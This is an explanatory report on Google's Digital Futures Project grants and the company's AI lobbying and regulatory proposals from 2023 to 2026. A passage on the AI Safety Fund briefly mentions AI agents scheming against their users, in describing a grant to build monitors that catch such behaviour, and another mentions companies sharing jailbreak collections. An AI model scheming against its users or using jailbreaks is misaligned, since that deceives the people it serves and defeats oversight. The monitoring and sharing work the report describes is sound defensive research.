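# Google's Digital Futures Project and Google's AI policy and lobbying agenda

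## What is the Digital Futures Project, and whom does it fund?

The Digital Futures Project, which Google launched on 11 September 2023, funds research on artificial intelligence (AI) policy and holds meetings about it. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, put $20 million into a Digital Futures Fund at the start and had raised the total to more than $35 million by April 2026. Most of the known recipients are think tanks and universities. During the same period, Google was publishing proposals for AI regulation and lobbying on AI law in Washington and Brussels, so people ask how independent of the company the research was.

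A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and publishes recommendations for policymakers. Most think tanks rely on donations because they have little to sell. The Brookings Institution, one of the oldest in Washington, gets more than 80% of its annual revenue from gifts and grants, and its donors include foundations, companies, governments and individuals. Corporate donations to think tanks are common. Google.org is part of Google and is led by a Google vice president. In Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025), its leaders trace it to a commitment that Google's founders made twenty-one years earlier, which included employees' time.

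Paying for research is legally distinct from lobbying. A lobbyist contacts legislators or officials on behalf of a client or employer to change a particular bill, rule or decision. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report this work, and Google's *Lobbying Report* (2025) is one such filing. A company that pays a think tank to study AI and cybersecurity is not lobbying by doing so, and the think tank need not lobby either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which receives money from Google, states that it does no lobbying. The distinction is less clear in practice, because legislators read think-tank papers and call their writers as witnesses, and a funder who picks the questions has some influence over what gets studied even if it never sees a draft.

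### The launch and the first ten grantees

Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink, director of Google.org, announced the programme in *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (2023). She gave three groups of questions as examples of what the fund would support. The first was about how AI will affect global security and how institutions and businesses can use it to protect themselves. The second was about work and the economy, including how to move workers into new jobs and how governments can use AI to raise productivity. The third was about which governance structures and cross-industry efforts "can best promote responsible AI innovation". Hoyer Gosselink acknowledged worries about bias, misinformation and fairness, but none of her sample questions was about when a government should forbid a use of AI, or whether companies should develop it more slowly. Grantees could still study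 these topics, since her questions were only examples.

She named ten first grantees, and they differ a good deal in politics and profession. Four work mainly on foreign policy and security:

- the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank with centres on several continents;
- the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which describes its policy work as bipartisan;
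- CNAS, a centrist defence think tank with many former officials on its staff;
- the Institute for Security and Technology, which brings technologists together with security officials.

Brookings studies most areas of domestic and foreign policy, and observers usually place it at the centre or centre-left. The Aspen Institute is best known for bringing together leaders with differing views. The R Street Institute, on the right, argues for free markets and limited government. The Leadership Conference Education Fund does research and public education for a coalition of civil-rights groups. MIT Work of the Future, a university group, studies technology and labour. SeedAI is a small nonprofit that tries to widen access to AI and teach policymakers about it.

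These organisations hold a real range of opinions, consistent with Hoyer Gosselink's promise of "a range of perspectives", but policymakers in Washington already listen to them all. None focuses mainly on criticising large technology companies, although civil-rights groups have pressed hard on discrimination by algorithms.

Besides the grants, Hoyer Gosselink promised to "organize convenings" of researchers, companies, officials and campaigners. She said in a statement for Axios' *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* that getting AI right would take "the proverbial village". One early product was an interview series called Future Together. Its first edition, Google's *What's Driving Optimism around AI in 2024* (2024), put the same questions to Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, and Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer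 of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google described the wider project there as one that "informs global policy debates", so from early on it presented the project as a contribution to policymaking as well as to knowledge.

### Grants outside the United States

The European branch opened on 28 November 2023 with €5 million from Google.org. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it at the European Business Summit in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (2023). The four grantees he named were the Fondation Nationale des Sciences Politiques, the foundation behind the Paris university Sciences Po; Das Progressive Zentrum, a centre-left think tank in Berlin; CEPS, a Brussels think tank on European policy; and OdiseIA, a network with roots in Spain that studies the social effects of AI. Their questions overlapped with the American ones but also covered how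 to "turbo-charge European innovation" and how to share AI's benefits while protecting vulnerable groups.

Walker did not say whether the €5 million came out of the original $20 million. Google's later figures suggest that it did. The original $20 million and the $15 million of 2026 add up to $35 million, and Google gives its worldwide total as "over $35 million". A separate European fund would have brought the total to around $40 million.

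Six more grantees followed within weeks, in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* attached a project to each, which makes it the most specific of the early announcements:

- The African Leadership University Foundation would study how AI might reduce poverty, hunger and disease in sub-Saharan Africa, and propose ways to govern its risks.
- The Startup Nation Policy Institute in Israel would look for the sectors where AI could bring the most growth.
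- The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in the United Arab Emirates would survey AI policy across the Middle East and North Africa.
- In Brazil, VoteLGBT would examine how AI can help people identify and fight political violence against LGBT people.
- A postgraduate programme at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo would study how Brazil governs AI and how its businesses use it.
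- The Wilson Center, an American institution, would investigate how AI could raise growth in Latin America and which policies would spread its use.

Growth and adoption are themes in several of these projects, but not all. VoteLGBT's project is unrelated to productivity, and the African and Brazilian university projects include governance. In 2024, Google said in *The AI Opportunity Fund to build an AI-ready workforce in Asia-Pacific* that the fund was also supporting think tanks, nonprofits and academics in that region, but did not name them.

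### The expansion of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 Google.org added $15 million. Maggie Johnson (2026), the global head of Google.org, set out three themes for the new grants in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*. "Work and the economy" covers labour markets and changes in particular sectors, such as manufacturing and healthcare. "Innovation and infrastructure" covers the energy and equipment that AI needs, and how they could help national competitiveness. "Security and governance" covers frameworks for responsible innovation and the use of AI to protect important institutions. The infrastructure theme was new, as Hoyer Gosselink's 2023 questions had not covered electricity or data centres. Governance had its own question at the launch but now shared a theme with security.

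Johnson named four recipients, which she called "a few of the organizations" in the new group. American Compass is a conservative think tank that breaks with free-market orthodoxy and favours industrial policy. The Urban Institute studies poverty, housing and taxation, and is usually considered centre-left. CENIA is Chile's national centre for AI research. CSIS had been among the first ten grantees in 2023.

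The project also supports individual scholars through a program for research on the economics of AI, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*. The first group has eight members, from universities including the London School of Economics, Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. Google's *AI and economy researchers* states that each receives $100,000 with no restrictions on its use, along with computing resources and early access to frontier AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Google's policy staff use "frontier" more narrowly, for advanced systems that could create serious risks to national security or public safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accordingly proposes separate measures for frontier AI and "widely-deployed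 AI".

Early access to new models is useful to economists because a study of last year's model may be out of date by the time it is published. The access also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though the cash comes without conditions.

The meetings grew too. In April 2026 Google and MIT FutureTech, a research group, held a forum in Washington on AI and the economy, and invited officials, business leaders and labour experts, among others. Google's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* cited work by Ben Armstrong and Julia Shah of MIT, which the project had supported. They had found that firms did best with AI tools that cut drudgery and helped workers learn and collaborate.

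### Who runs it

Google.org pays for the grants, and its directors announced both the launch and the expansion. The policy side of the company presents the work, and the project's main pages are on Google's public policy site. Walker, who launched the European branch, is quoted at the top of Google's *Supporting AI Innovation*, where the company says it hopes the research and discussion will help shape "global, pro-innovation frameworks that help unlock AI's full potential for everyone". This statement of the research programme's purpose repeats a phrase from Google's advocacy. Walker had used the words "global, pro-innovation frameworks" in his Brussels speech, where he also asked for proportionate, risk-based rules built on existing law.

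Google also describes the researchers' views as independent in *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance*, one of the pages that collect the funded papers, and adds that it "does not endorse any specific proposals or recommendations." The two statements are compatible, because a company can hope for a certain kind of law and still pay people to study the subject without interfering with their conclusions. But Google's staff also chose the page's quotations from Brookings and Carnegie scholars and set them among headings of their own, such as "The benefits of a decentralized AI governing model", so visitors see the research as Google has selected it.

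Google's American government affairs and public policy team also funds many of the same organisations, and publishes a yearly list of the groups to which it contributes most. The 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes five of the first ten grantees (Aspen, Brookings, Carnegie, CSIS and R Street) and all three American recipients that Johnson named in 2026. CSIS is in both sets, so seven organisations receive money from both Google's policy office and its philanthropy. The list doesn't include amounts, and the groups on it change. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) reported that Google had removed more than 200 groups early that year.

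### What the public can find out

Google has named 23 organisations as grantees across its announcements, plus the eight scholars, but it has not published a full list. Its project pages do not give the size of any grant to an institution, the criteria Google.org used to choose recipients, or the terms of any grant agreement.

Google's pages of funded research cannot be used as a list of grantees. *Strengthening Cybersecurity in an AI-Powered Future* has twelve entries, eight of them by R Street, which gives some idea of who produced the most on that subject. The economic page, *Transforming Economies and Improving Lives Through AI*, is harder to use because its "Supported research" includes papers by Google Research, Google.org and Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Google writes on both pages that the grants also go to "private sector stakeholders", a category missing from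 the launch announcement, but it does not identify any company as a grantee.

The grantees' own records add a little information. The Brookings Institution (2024) grouped its donors into bands by gift size for the half-year that included the launch, and the Brookings Institution (2026) did the same for the second half of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the CNAS supporters' page and CSIS's *Our Donors* cover full financial years.

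| Recipient | Period | Entries for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | July–December 2023 | Google.org: $2 million or more; Google, Inc.: $250,000–$499,999 |
| Brookings Institution | July–December 2025 | Google.org: $500,000–$999,999 |
| Carnegie Endowment | July 2023–June 2024 | Google: $550,000–$999,999; Google India: $25,000–$99,999 |
| CNAS | October 2023–September 2024 | Google LLC: $250,000–$499,999 |
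| CSIS | October 2024–September 2025 | Google LLC: $100,000–$249,999 |

None of these entries separately identifies a Digital Futures grant. Brookings did not state the purpose of Google.org's gift in late 2023, but if all of it came from the fund, Brookings received at least a tenth of the first $20 million. Carnegie assigned its main Google money to its corporate donors' circle and its technology programme without giving the amount for each. CNAS listed Google, not Google.org, as the donor. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* does not include Google.org among the foundations that gave $250,000 or more, and its figures are too recent to cover the 2023 grant.

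Google may have given some of the money through the Tides Foundation, which it calls its "grant administration partner" for a different programme. Tides is among CSIS's largest foundation donors, and it gave Carnegie between $1 million and $2 million for the technology programme in the year after the launch. But Tides handles money for many donors, and these records don't connect either gift to Google.

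Google.org's gifts to AI policy groups are not necessarily part of the fund, either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports between $1 million and $10 million from Google.org in its *Funding Policy*, but Google did not name the centre in any of its announcements of Digital Futures grantees.

The nearest thing to evidence about the grants' terms is what recipients promise about donors in general. Carnegie does not let donors approve drafts, choose participants or influence findings. CNAS claims sole editorial control over its projects and publications. These firm commitments apply to Google as to any other donor, but they govern what happens after a grant arrives. They do not show which proposals Google.org turned down, or whether its staff helped frame the questions in the ones it accepted.

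## How did the fund fit with Google's other AI policy work in 2023?

Google had already told governments what it wanted from AI policy when it launched the fund. It published *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* on 19 May 2023, almost four months before it named the fund's first grantees. Google grouped its requests under three pillars: opportunity, responsibility and security. It opposed any halt to AI development, arguing that a halt would probably fail and that countries trying one risked falling behind.

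### The requests of May 2023

In much of the opportunity pillar, Google asked governments to fund basic research, shared computing power for academics and small firms, and retraining for workers displaced by AI. The pillar also included legal requests that directly affected Google's business. Developers train large AI models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it copyrighted and some of it about identifiable people. Google wanted copyright systems to allow "appropriate and fair use" of protected works while leaving publishers some control over copying, and it wanted privacy law to allow models' "incidental use" of personal data on the open web. It also asked for safe harbours in competition law to protect AI companies that cooperate on safety research, because agreements between rivals can break that law.

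Under responsibility, Google called for risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Existing regulators, such as those that handle discrimination or safety, would have to publish detailed guidance on how their powers apply to AI. Developers of high-risk systems would have to document the intended uses and known risks, put the systems through an expert risk assessment, and disclose the results, except for trade secrets. Companies that broke the rules would face proportionate penalties and have a chance to fix the problem.

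These would have been legal duties, so Google was asking for some binding regulation, but the details gave companies considerable discretion. The experts could be "independent internal or external" ones, so a company could use its own staff. Google defined a system as high-risk if its intended use could seriously harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services, so a general-purpose model would not qualify just by being powerful. When discussing security, Google did suggest that governments consider thresholds of size or capability above which a system needs extra oversight, but it proposed no figures.

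Google also proposed a Global Forum on AI, an idea that became important two months later. The forum would be modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and would agree on common practice in watermarking and in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Google called it a "multistakeholder partnership" in the paper. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, the post that introduced the paper, Walker (2023) described a narrower body that "leading companies could come together to form".

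### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced that Google and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, with outside experts taking part;
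- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
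- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House listed PaLM 2, then Google's leading language model, as one example of the models that future ones would have to surpass, so those commitments did not apply to it. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

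No one could fine a company for breaking these promises. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still act against a company that plainly broke a public promise, but this is much weaker oversight than a regulator with inspectors would provide. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) agreed that they had to lead to binding regulation. Google named CNAS as a grantee seven weeks later, so Scharre's view evidently did not disqualify it.

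Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

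Google came third with 76.7%, or 23 points out of 30, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80%. The average was 53.3%. Google earned every point for labelling AI-generated content, and only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Google did worse on protecting model weights, earning one point out of three, with no public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero in that category. Google also missed two points that only OpenAI and Anthropic earned, one for red-teaming that covered all the listed types of risk and one for sharing non-public information with government.

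The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero meant that the researchers had found no public proof, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their models. Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* states that the British government's AI Safety Institute had access to some of its most capable models, but Google did not get the point for sharing information with government. Wang and colleagues could also be generous, giving credit for modest steps when a commitment was vaguely worded. They could not tell whether companies had changed anything because of their promises, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Google said it had made "significant progress toward living up to our commitments".

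### The Frontier Model Forum and its safety fund

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a joint statement, the companies promised to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge about risks with governments and others, and support AI applications that address society's greatest challenges. Their examples of these challenges repeated the eighth White House commitment almost word for word. Under the second commitment, each company had agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and the four founders met it by creating the Forum.

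The Forum also resembled what Google had proposed in May, especially Walker's version. Only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models could join, and the founders would consult governments and civil society as outsiders. The resemblance does not show that Google designed the Forum, since three competitors co-founded it and the White House had obtained a similar promise from all four companies.

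Some observers expected the Forum to lobby. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, interviewed Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying. Fagan counted any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking as lobbying, which is broader than the legal definition. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but still use it, because companies would always know more than regulators about how their systems work. He thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence.

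The Forum's later work has been mostly technical, with some policy advice. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. During 2025 the Forum published technical reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside assessments. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying new capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum added that its arrangements ensured "antitrust compliance", so the companies had found a way to cooperate within the competition law that had worried Google in 2023.

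The Frontier Model Forum's policy work, listed in its *Publications*, includes five responses to US government consultations and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In 2025, Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, held Google's seat on the Forum's board, and most of the other companies also sent policy executives. The Forum may not remain its founders' only joint body. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed a report that the three companies intended to set up a separate standards organisation without government oversight.

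In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic partners created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. This gave Google a part in two research funds within two months, and the funds paid for different kinds of work.

| | Digital Futures Fund | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $20 million in 2023; over $35 million by April 2026 | Over $10 million in 2023; $12 million by December 2025 |
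| Donors | Google.org | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Subject | Policy on security, work and governance | Technical research on testing and controlling advanced models |
| Typical recipients | Think tanks and universities | Universities, safety research groups and specialist firms |
| Selection | Google.org has not published its criteria | Requests for proposals; over 100 applications for 11 grants in the second round |

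The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. A second round in 2025 distributed more than $5.2 million, including a grant to Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists every recipient in that round and its project, but Google has been less open about its own fund.

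The AI Safety Fund also has an independence problem. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it at first. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an association of AI companies now manages grants for testing AI companies' models. The research is also useful to those companies, which need good tests for their own products.

The two funds also drew on some of the same professional networks. The Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, had led work on AI at Brookings, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. Brookings was among the first Digital Futures grantees. His appointment is weak evidence of coordination between the funds, because few people in 2023 had experience in both AI and Washington policy.

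### The launch and the Senate

Google announced the Digital Futures Project on Monday 11 September 2023. The next day eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed the White House commitments. On Wednesday the Senate held the first of its AI Insight Forums, private meetings at which senators heard from technology executives and others before writing AI legislation. Parisi (2023), in *Google Digital Futures Project Pumps $20M into Responsible AI*, described the fund's launch as coming "on the eve" of the forum. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was on the guest list.

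The timing was convenient for Google because its chief executive could point to a new research programme when he arrived. No public document shows that Google chose the date for that reason, and the month had so many political events that almost any date would have been close to one.

*Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) was prepared for the Senate forum of 1 November. In it, Doshi wrote that the company could not make AI safe on its own. "That's why we created a $20M Digital Futures Fund", she continued, and immediately afterwards she mentioned the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund. Google was therefore citing its research grants to legislators within two months of the launch, alongside its industry safety work, as proof that it cooperated with others.

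Doshi also described the fund differently than Hoyer Gosselink had. She told the senators that its purpose was research and discussion on "AI safety, security, and responsibility". She left out jobs and productivity, the subject of one of the three launch questions. Her wording suited a session on high-impact uses of AI, but it made the policy fund sound more like the technical one than it was.

### From harms to benefits

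Two weeks later Google published a second policy paper, *The AI Opportunity Agenda*. Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies had just agreed a code of conduct for AI developers. Google welcomed both and argued that governments should now give comparable attention to AI's benefits. Walker (2023) wrote in *An opportunity agenda for AI* that it was "time to widen the aperture" and think about "opportunities to seize" as well as harms to avoid.

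The AI Opportunity Agenda has three parts. In the part on infrastructure and innovation, Google proposed an international pool of computing power and data for researchers and small firms. It also made its earlier legal requests firmer. In May it had asked for "appropriate and fair use" of copyrighted works, but now it wanted exceptions that let developers train models on publicly available data. It called such a framework a strong predictor of which countries would lead in AI. In the part on workers, it suggested a "global AI corps" to give people practical experience with the technology, and an "AI adjustment assistance program" for those whose jobs AI affects. In the part on spreading AI's use through government and small business, Google, one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, included a request for "cloud-first standards" in public purchasing.

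Google still supported risk-based rules and wrote that they would make clear which uses of AI were "disallowed". But it left out the May list of duties for high-risk systems and asked regulators to consider which rules would help businesses adopt AI. It also wanted regulators to hold AI systems to the same expectations as older methods, arguing that an imperfect AI system can still improve on what it replaces.

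The November paper differed from the May agenda in emphasis. Opportunity had been the first of the three pillars in May, with the longest list of recommendations, and Google presented the November paper as building on that agenda. Walker told Fox Business (*Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*) that responsibility and opportunity were "two sides of the same coin". Even so, a government that followed only the November paper would have put far more effort into promoting AI than into keeping it in check.

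### The fund's questions beside the two papers

The three questions that Hoyer Gosselink listed in September correspond closely to the pillars of May.

| 2023 Policy Agenda (May) | Digital Futures Project (September) | AI Opportunity Agenda (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity: research, growth and training for workers | How AI will affect work, and how governments can use it to raise productivity | The main subject of all three parts |
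| Responsibility: risk-based rules and shared industry standards | Which governance structures and cross-industry efforts best promote responsible innovation | Passages on law and regulation within two of the parts |
| Security: preventing misuse and studying the safety of advanced models | How AI will affect global security and protect institutions | No part of its own |

This match alone is weak evidence of a plan. Most people in AI policy were discussing jobs, security and governance in 2023, and a foundation with no stake in the industry might have picked the same three subjects. Google's framing of them is more distinctive. The productivity question is based on the assumption that governments should use AI, and the governance question on the assumption that the aim is to promote innovation. Both assumptions appear throughout the company's policy papers.

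Google linked the fund directly to its policy proposals in the November paper. It said that universities, foundations and civil society should study what had and had not helped workers prepare for earlier technologies, so that training programmes could serve low-paid and rural workers better. It promised to support this research "through our Digital Futures Project" and to apply the results. In May it had asked governments to pay for studies of the future of work, and by November its own fund had a role in the same plan. The pledge ends with "AI-enabled jobs of the future", a phrase Hoyer Gosselink had used at the launch, and the paper repeats the call for "collaboration and deep engagement" from her statement to Axios.

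Google's philanthropic and policy staff were therefore working from shared themes, and by November the company was planning to use the fund's research in its policy work. But none of these documents shows Google telling a grantee what to conclude. Neither paper could have drawn much on the funded research, since the first came out before the fund existed and the second only nine weeks after its launch. The workforce question was also fairly open. Google conceded in the same paper that older schemes to help displaced workers had been "insufficient", so a grantee who found that retraining often fails would not have contradicted the company, although one who concluded that governments should slow the spread of AI would have.

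## What has Google wanted from AI regulation in the United States and the European Union?

In its May 2023 agenda, Google called for existing regulators to apply their powers to AI. A month later, in response to the US government's questions about AI accountability, it said the country did not also need a new regulator. Google held that position until 2026, when it proposed a new body for the most powerful models.

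### A hub instead of a "Department of AI"

In April 2023, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. It had received more than 1,400 comments by 12 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. OpenAI and Microsoft called for a national agency that would license AI developers. Google preferred what it called a "hub-and-spoke approach", according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI*.

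The spokes in this model are the agencies that already regulate particular industries, such as banking, medicine and transport, and each would oversee AI in its own field. The hub would provide technical expertise. Google suggested giving this role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance. A bank that used AI to approve loans would still answer to banking regulators, who could ask NIST for advice on testing the system.

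Supporters of this approach argue that hospitals and transport companies use AI too differently for common rules to suit either. They also warn that licensing would favour established companies and burden open-source developers. The R Street Institute, which became a grantee three months later, opposed a single AI department in its own comments, according to the institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*.

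The hub-and-spoke model's weak point is that NIST, its hub, cannot enforce anything. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* supported the model only if the central agency had real regulatory authority. The advocacy group thought one dedicated regulator would evaluate general-purpose models better than 20 agencies with little understanding of them. This objection is stronger for general-purpose models than for software built for one industry. A banking regulator can examine a lending system, but no industry regulator is clearly responsible for a model that could help someone write malware.

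According to Search Engine Journal, Google told the NTIA that audits, assessments and certifications could help show that a system was trustworthy, but would be hard to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks.

### Seven principles and a California bill

A year later Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, made the hub-and-spoke model one of seven recommendations:

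1. Support responsible innovation, with more spending on both AI research and safeguards.
2. Regulate what AI systems produce, and leave the science behind them alone.
3. Let developers train on publicly available material, but give website owners a machine-readable way to opt out.
4. Fill gaps in existing law without duplicating it.
5. Give existing agencies the powers and skills to deal with AI.
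6. Set up a hub of expertise at an agency such as NIST.
7. Take a national approach that fits international standards where possible.

Walker also endorsed five bills mentioned in an AI policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of senators. He was less happy with state legislatures, where he counted more than 600 AI bills. He wanted lawmakers to intervene "at points of actual harm" without inhibiting research in general.

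One of those bills was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive and powerful models to test whether they could enable mass-casualty events or major cyberattacks, among other dangers. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing service. Google opposed the bill, writing to lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment" (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). Google declined to comment to The Markup on the whistleblower provisions. Meta and Microsoft also sent letters about the bill, while Anthropic offered its support in return for amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

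California's SB 1047 went against several of Walker's principles. It was a state bill, and it would have placed duties on a model's developer before anyone had used the model to cause harm. Although Google disliked California's approach to very large models, it had itself suggested in May 2023 that governments consider extra oversight for models above some threshold of size or capability. SB 1047 set a threshold of this kind, covering systems that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power.

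### The Action Plan comments of 2025

Google objected to state laws more forcefully when the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. In its formal response (2025), dated 13 March, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Google argued that a single framework would protect national security and prevent a "chaotic patchwork" from slowing AI development.

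A company that releases one model nationwide has an interest in following one set of rules. At the federal level, Google asked the Commerce Department and NIST to lead on voluntary evaluations for major AI risks, write security guidelines, and research ways to make models harder to tamper with. If Congress had overridden state rules and adopted only these measures, developers would have had few binding duties specific to frontier models.

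In the filing, Google also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Its detailed requests began with energy. Besides preemption, it asked for copyright exceptions for AI training, export controls that would not disadvantage American cloud companies, and easier ways to challenge mistaken patents.

By June 2026, Google had softened its language about states. Its paper that month said it had supported state laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, though it did not name any. The paper said the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, and did not use the word preemption. California and New York already had such requirements. Illinois went further on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires leading developers to undergo independent audits every year,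 according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the law. Google did not immediately answer a reporter's request for comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, but that does not establish whether it supported or opposed the law.

### The FARO proposal

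The main proposal in the June 2026 paper is a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Google models it mainly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first this could mean any model whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Google considers this a poor measure of danger, so NIST or the FARO would quickly replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

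The industry would pay for the FARO, which could then offer salaries high enough to attract AI specialists. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, in proportions Google did not specify. A federal agency would supervise the FARO, and Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. In the existing bodies Google cited, the supervising agency has the final veto.

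**Duties before release.** Each developer would publish its own safety framework, covering risk levels and the response to each, protection of unreleased model weights, internal oversight, and plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed this framework and tested the model properly. It would also give the government early access to models that advanced the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security.

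Professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its own framework. These audits would be procedural, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. Once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, it could require substantive audits of the models.

**Confidentiality.** Auditors would see a predefined set of documents. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. The public would see the company's framework, but not the auditors' judgement of whether the company had followed it.

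Google did not make it entirely clear whether the early audits would be compulsory. The paper describes bodies like FINRA as writing and enforcing "binding rules", but it says only that developers "could" hire auditors in the first stage. Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the post that launched the paper. Illinois requires audits, so a FARO that replaced state law at this stage might have reduced the legal duties of the largest developers.

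### Gondwe's criticism and Walker's defence

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, criticized the plan in Tech Policy Press. He pointed out that the regulated companies would fund the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He was also troubled by Google's wish to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator must be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and Gondwe feared that officials would come to treat a company's release schedule as a national interest.

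He did not reject the FARO outright, but he wanted a majority of its board to represent the public interest and a law requiring companies to fund it through an independent administrator. He also wanted limits on officials moving between the FARO and its members, and public summaries of the audits with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets.

Gondwe's broader complaint was about the harms that Google left to existing law. Most laws depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible. He gave the example of a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting. The newsroom may fail even if no chatbot copies an article closely enough to break the law. Under Google's plan, a new institution would deal with cyberattacks and weapons, but gradual harms like this one would have no dedicated regulator.

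Walker had answered some of these concerns a few days earlier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He argued that models change every few months, while a statute may stay the same for years, and that a private body could hire computer scientists at market rates. The FARO would work alongside classified government testing, not replace it. Kevin Frazier, the host, suggested that the FARO might become a "regulatory moat" protecting big companies, or another slow bureaucracy. Walker called these the right questions and said that the FARO's designers should learn about boards and incentives from similar bodies.

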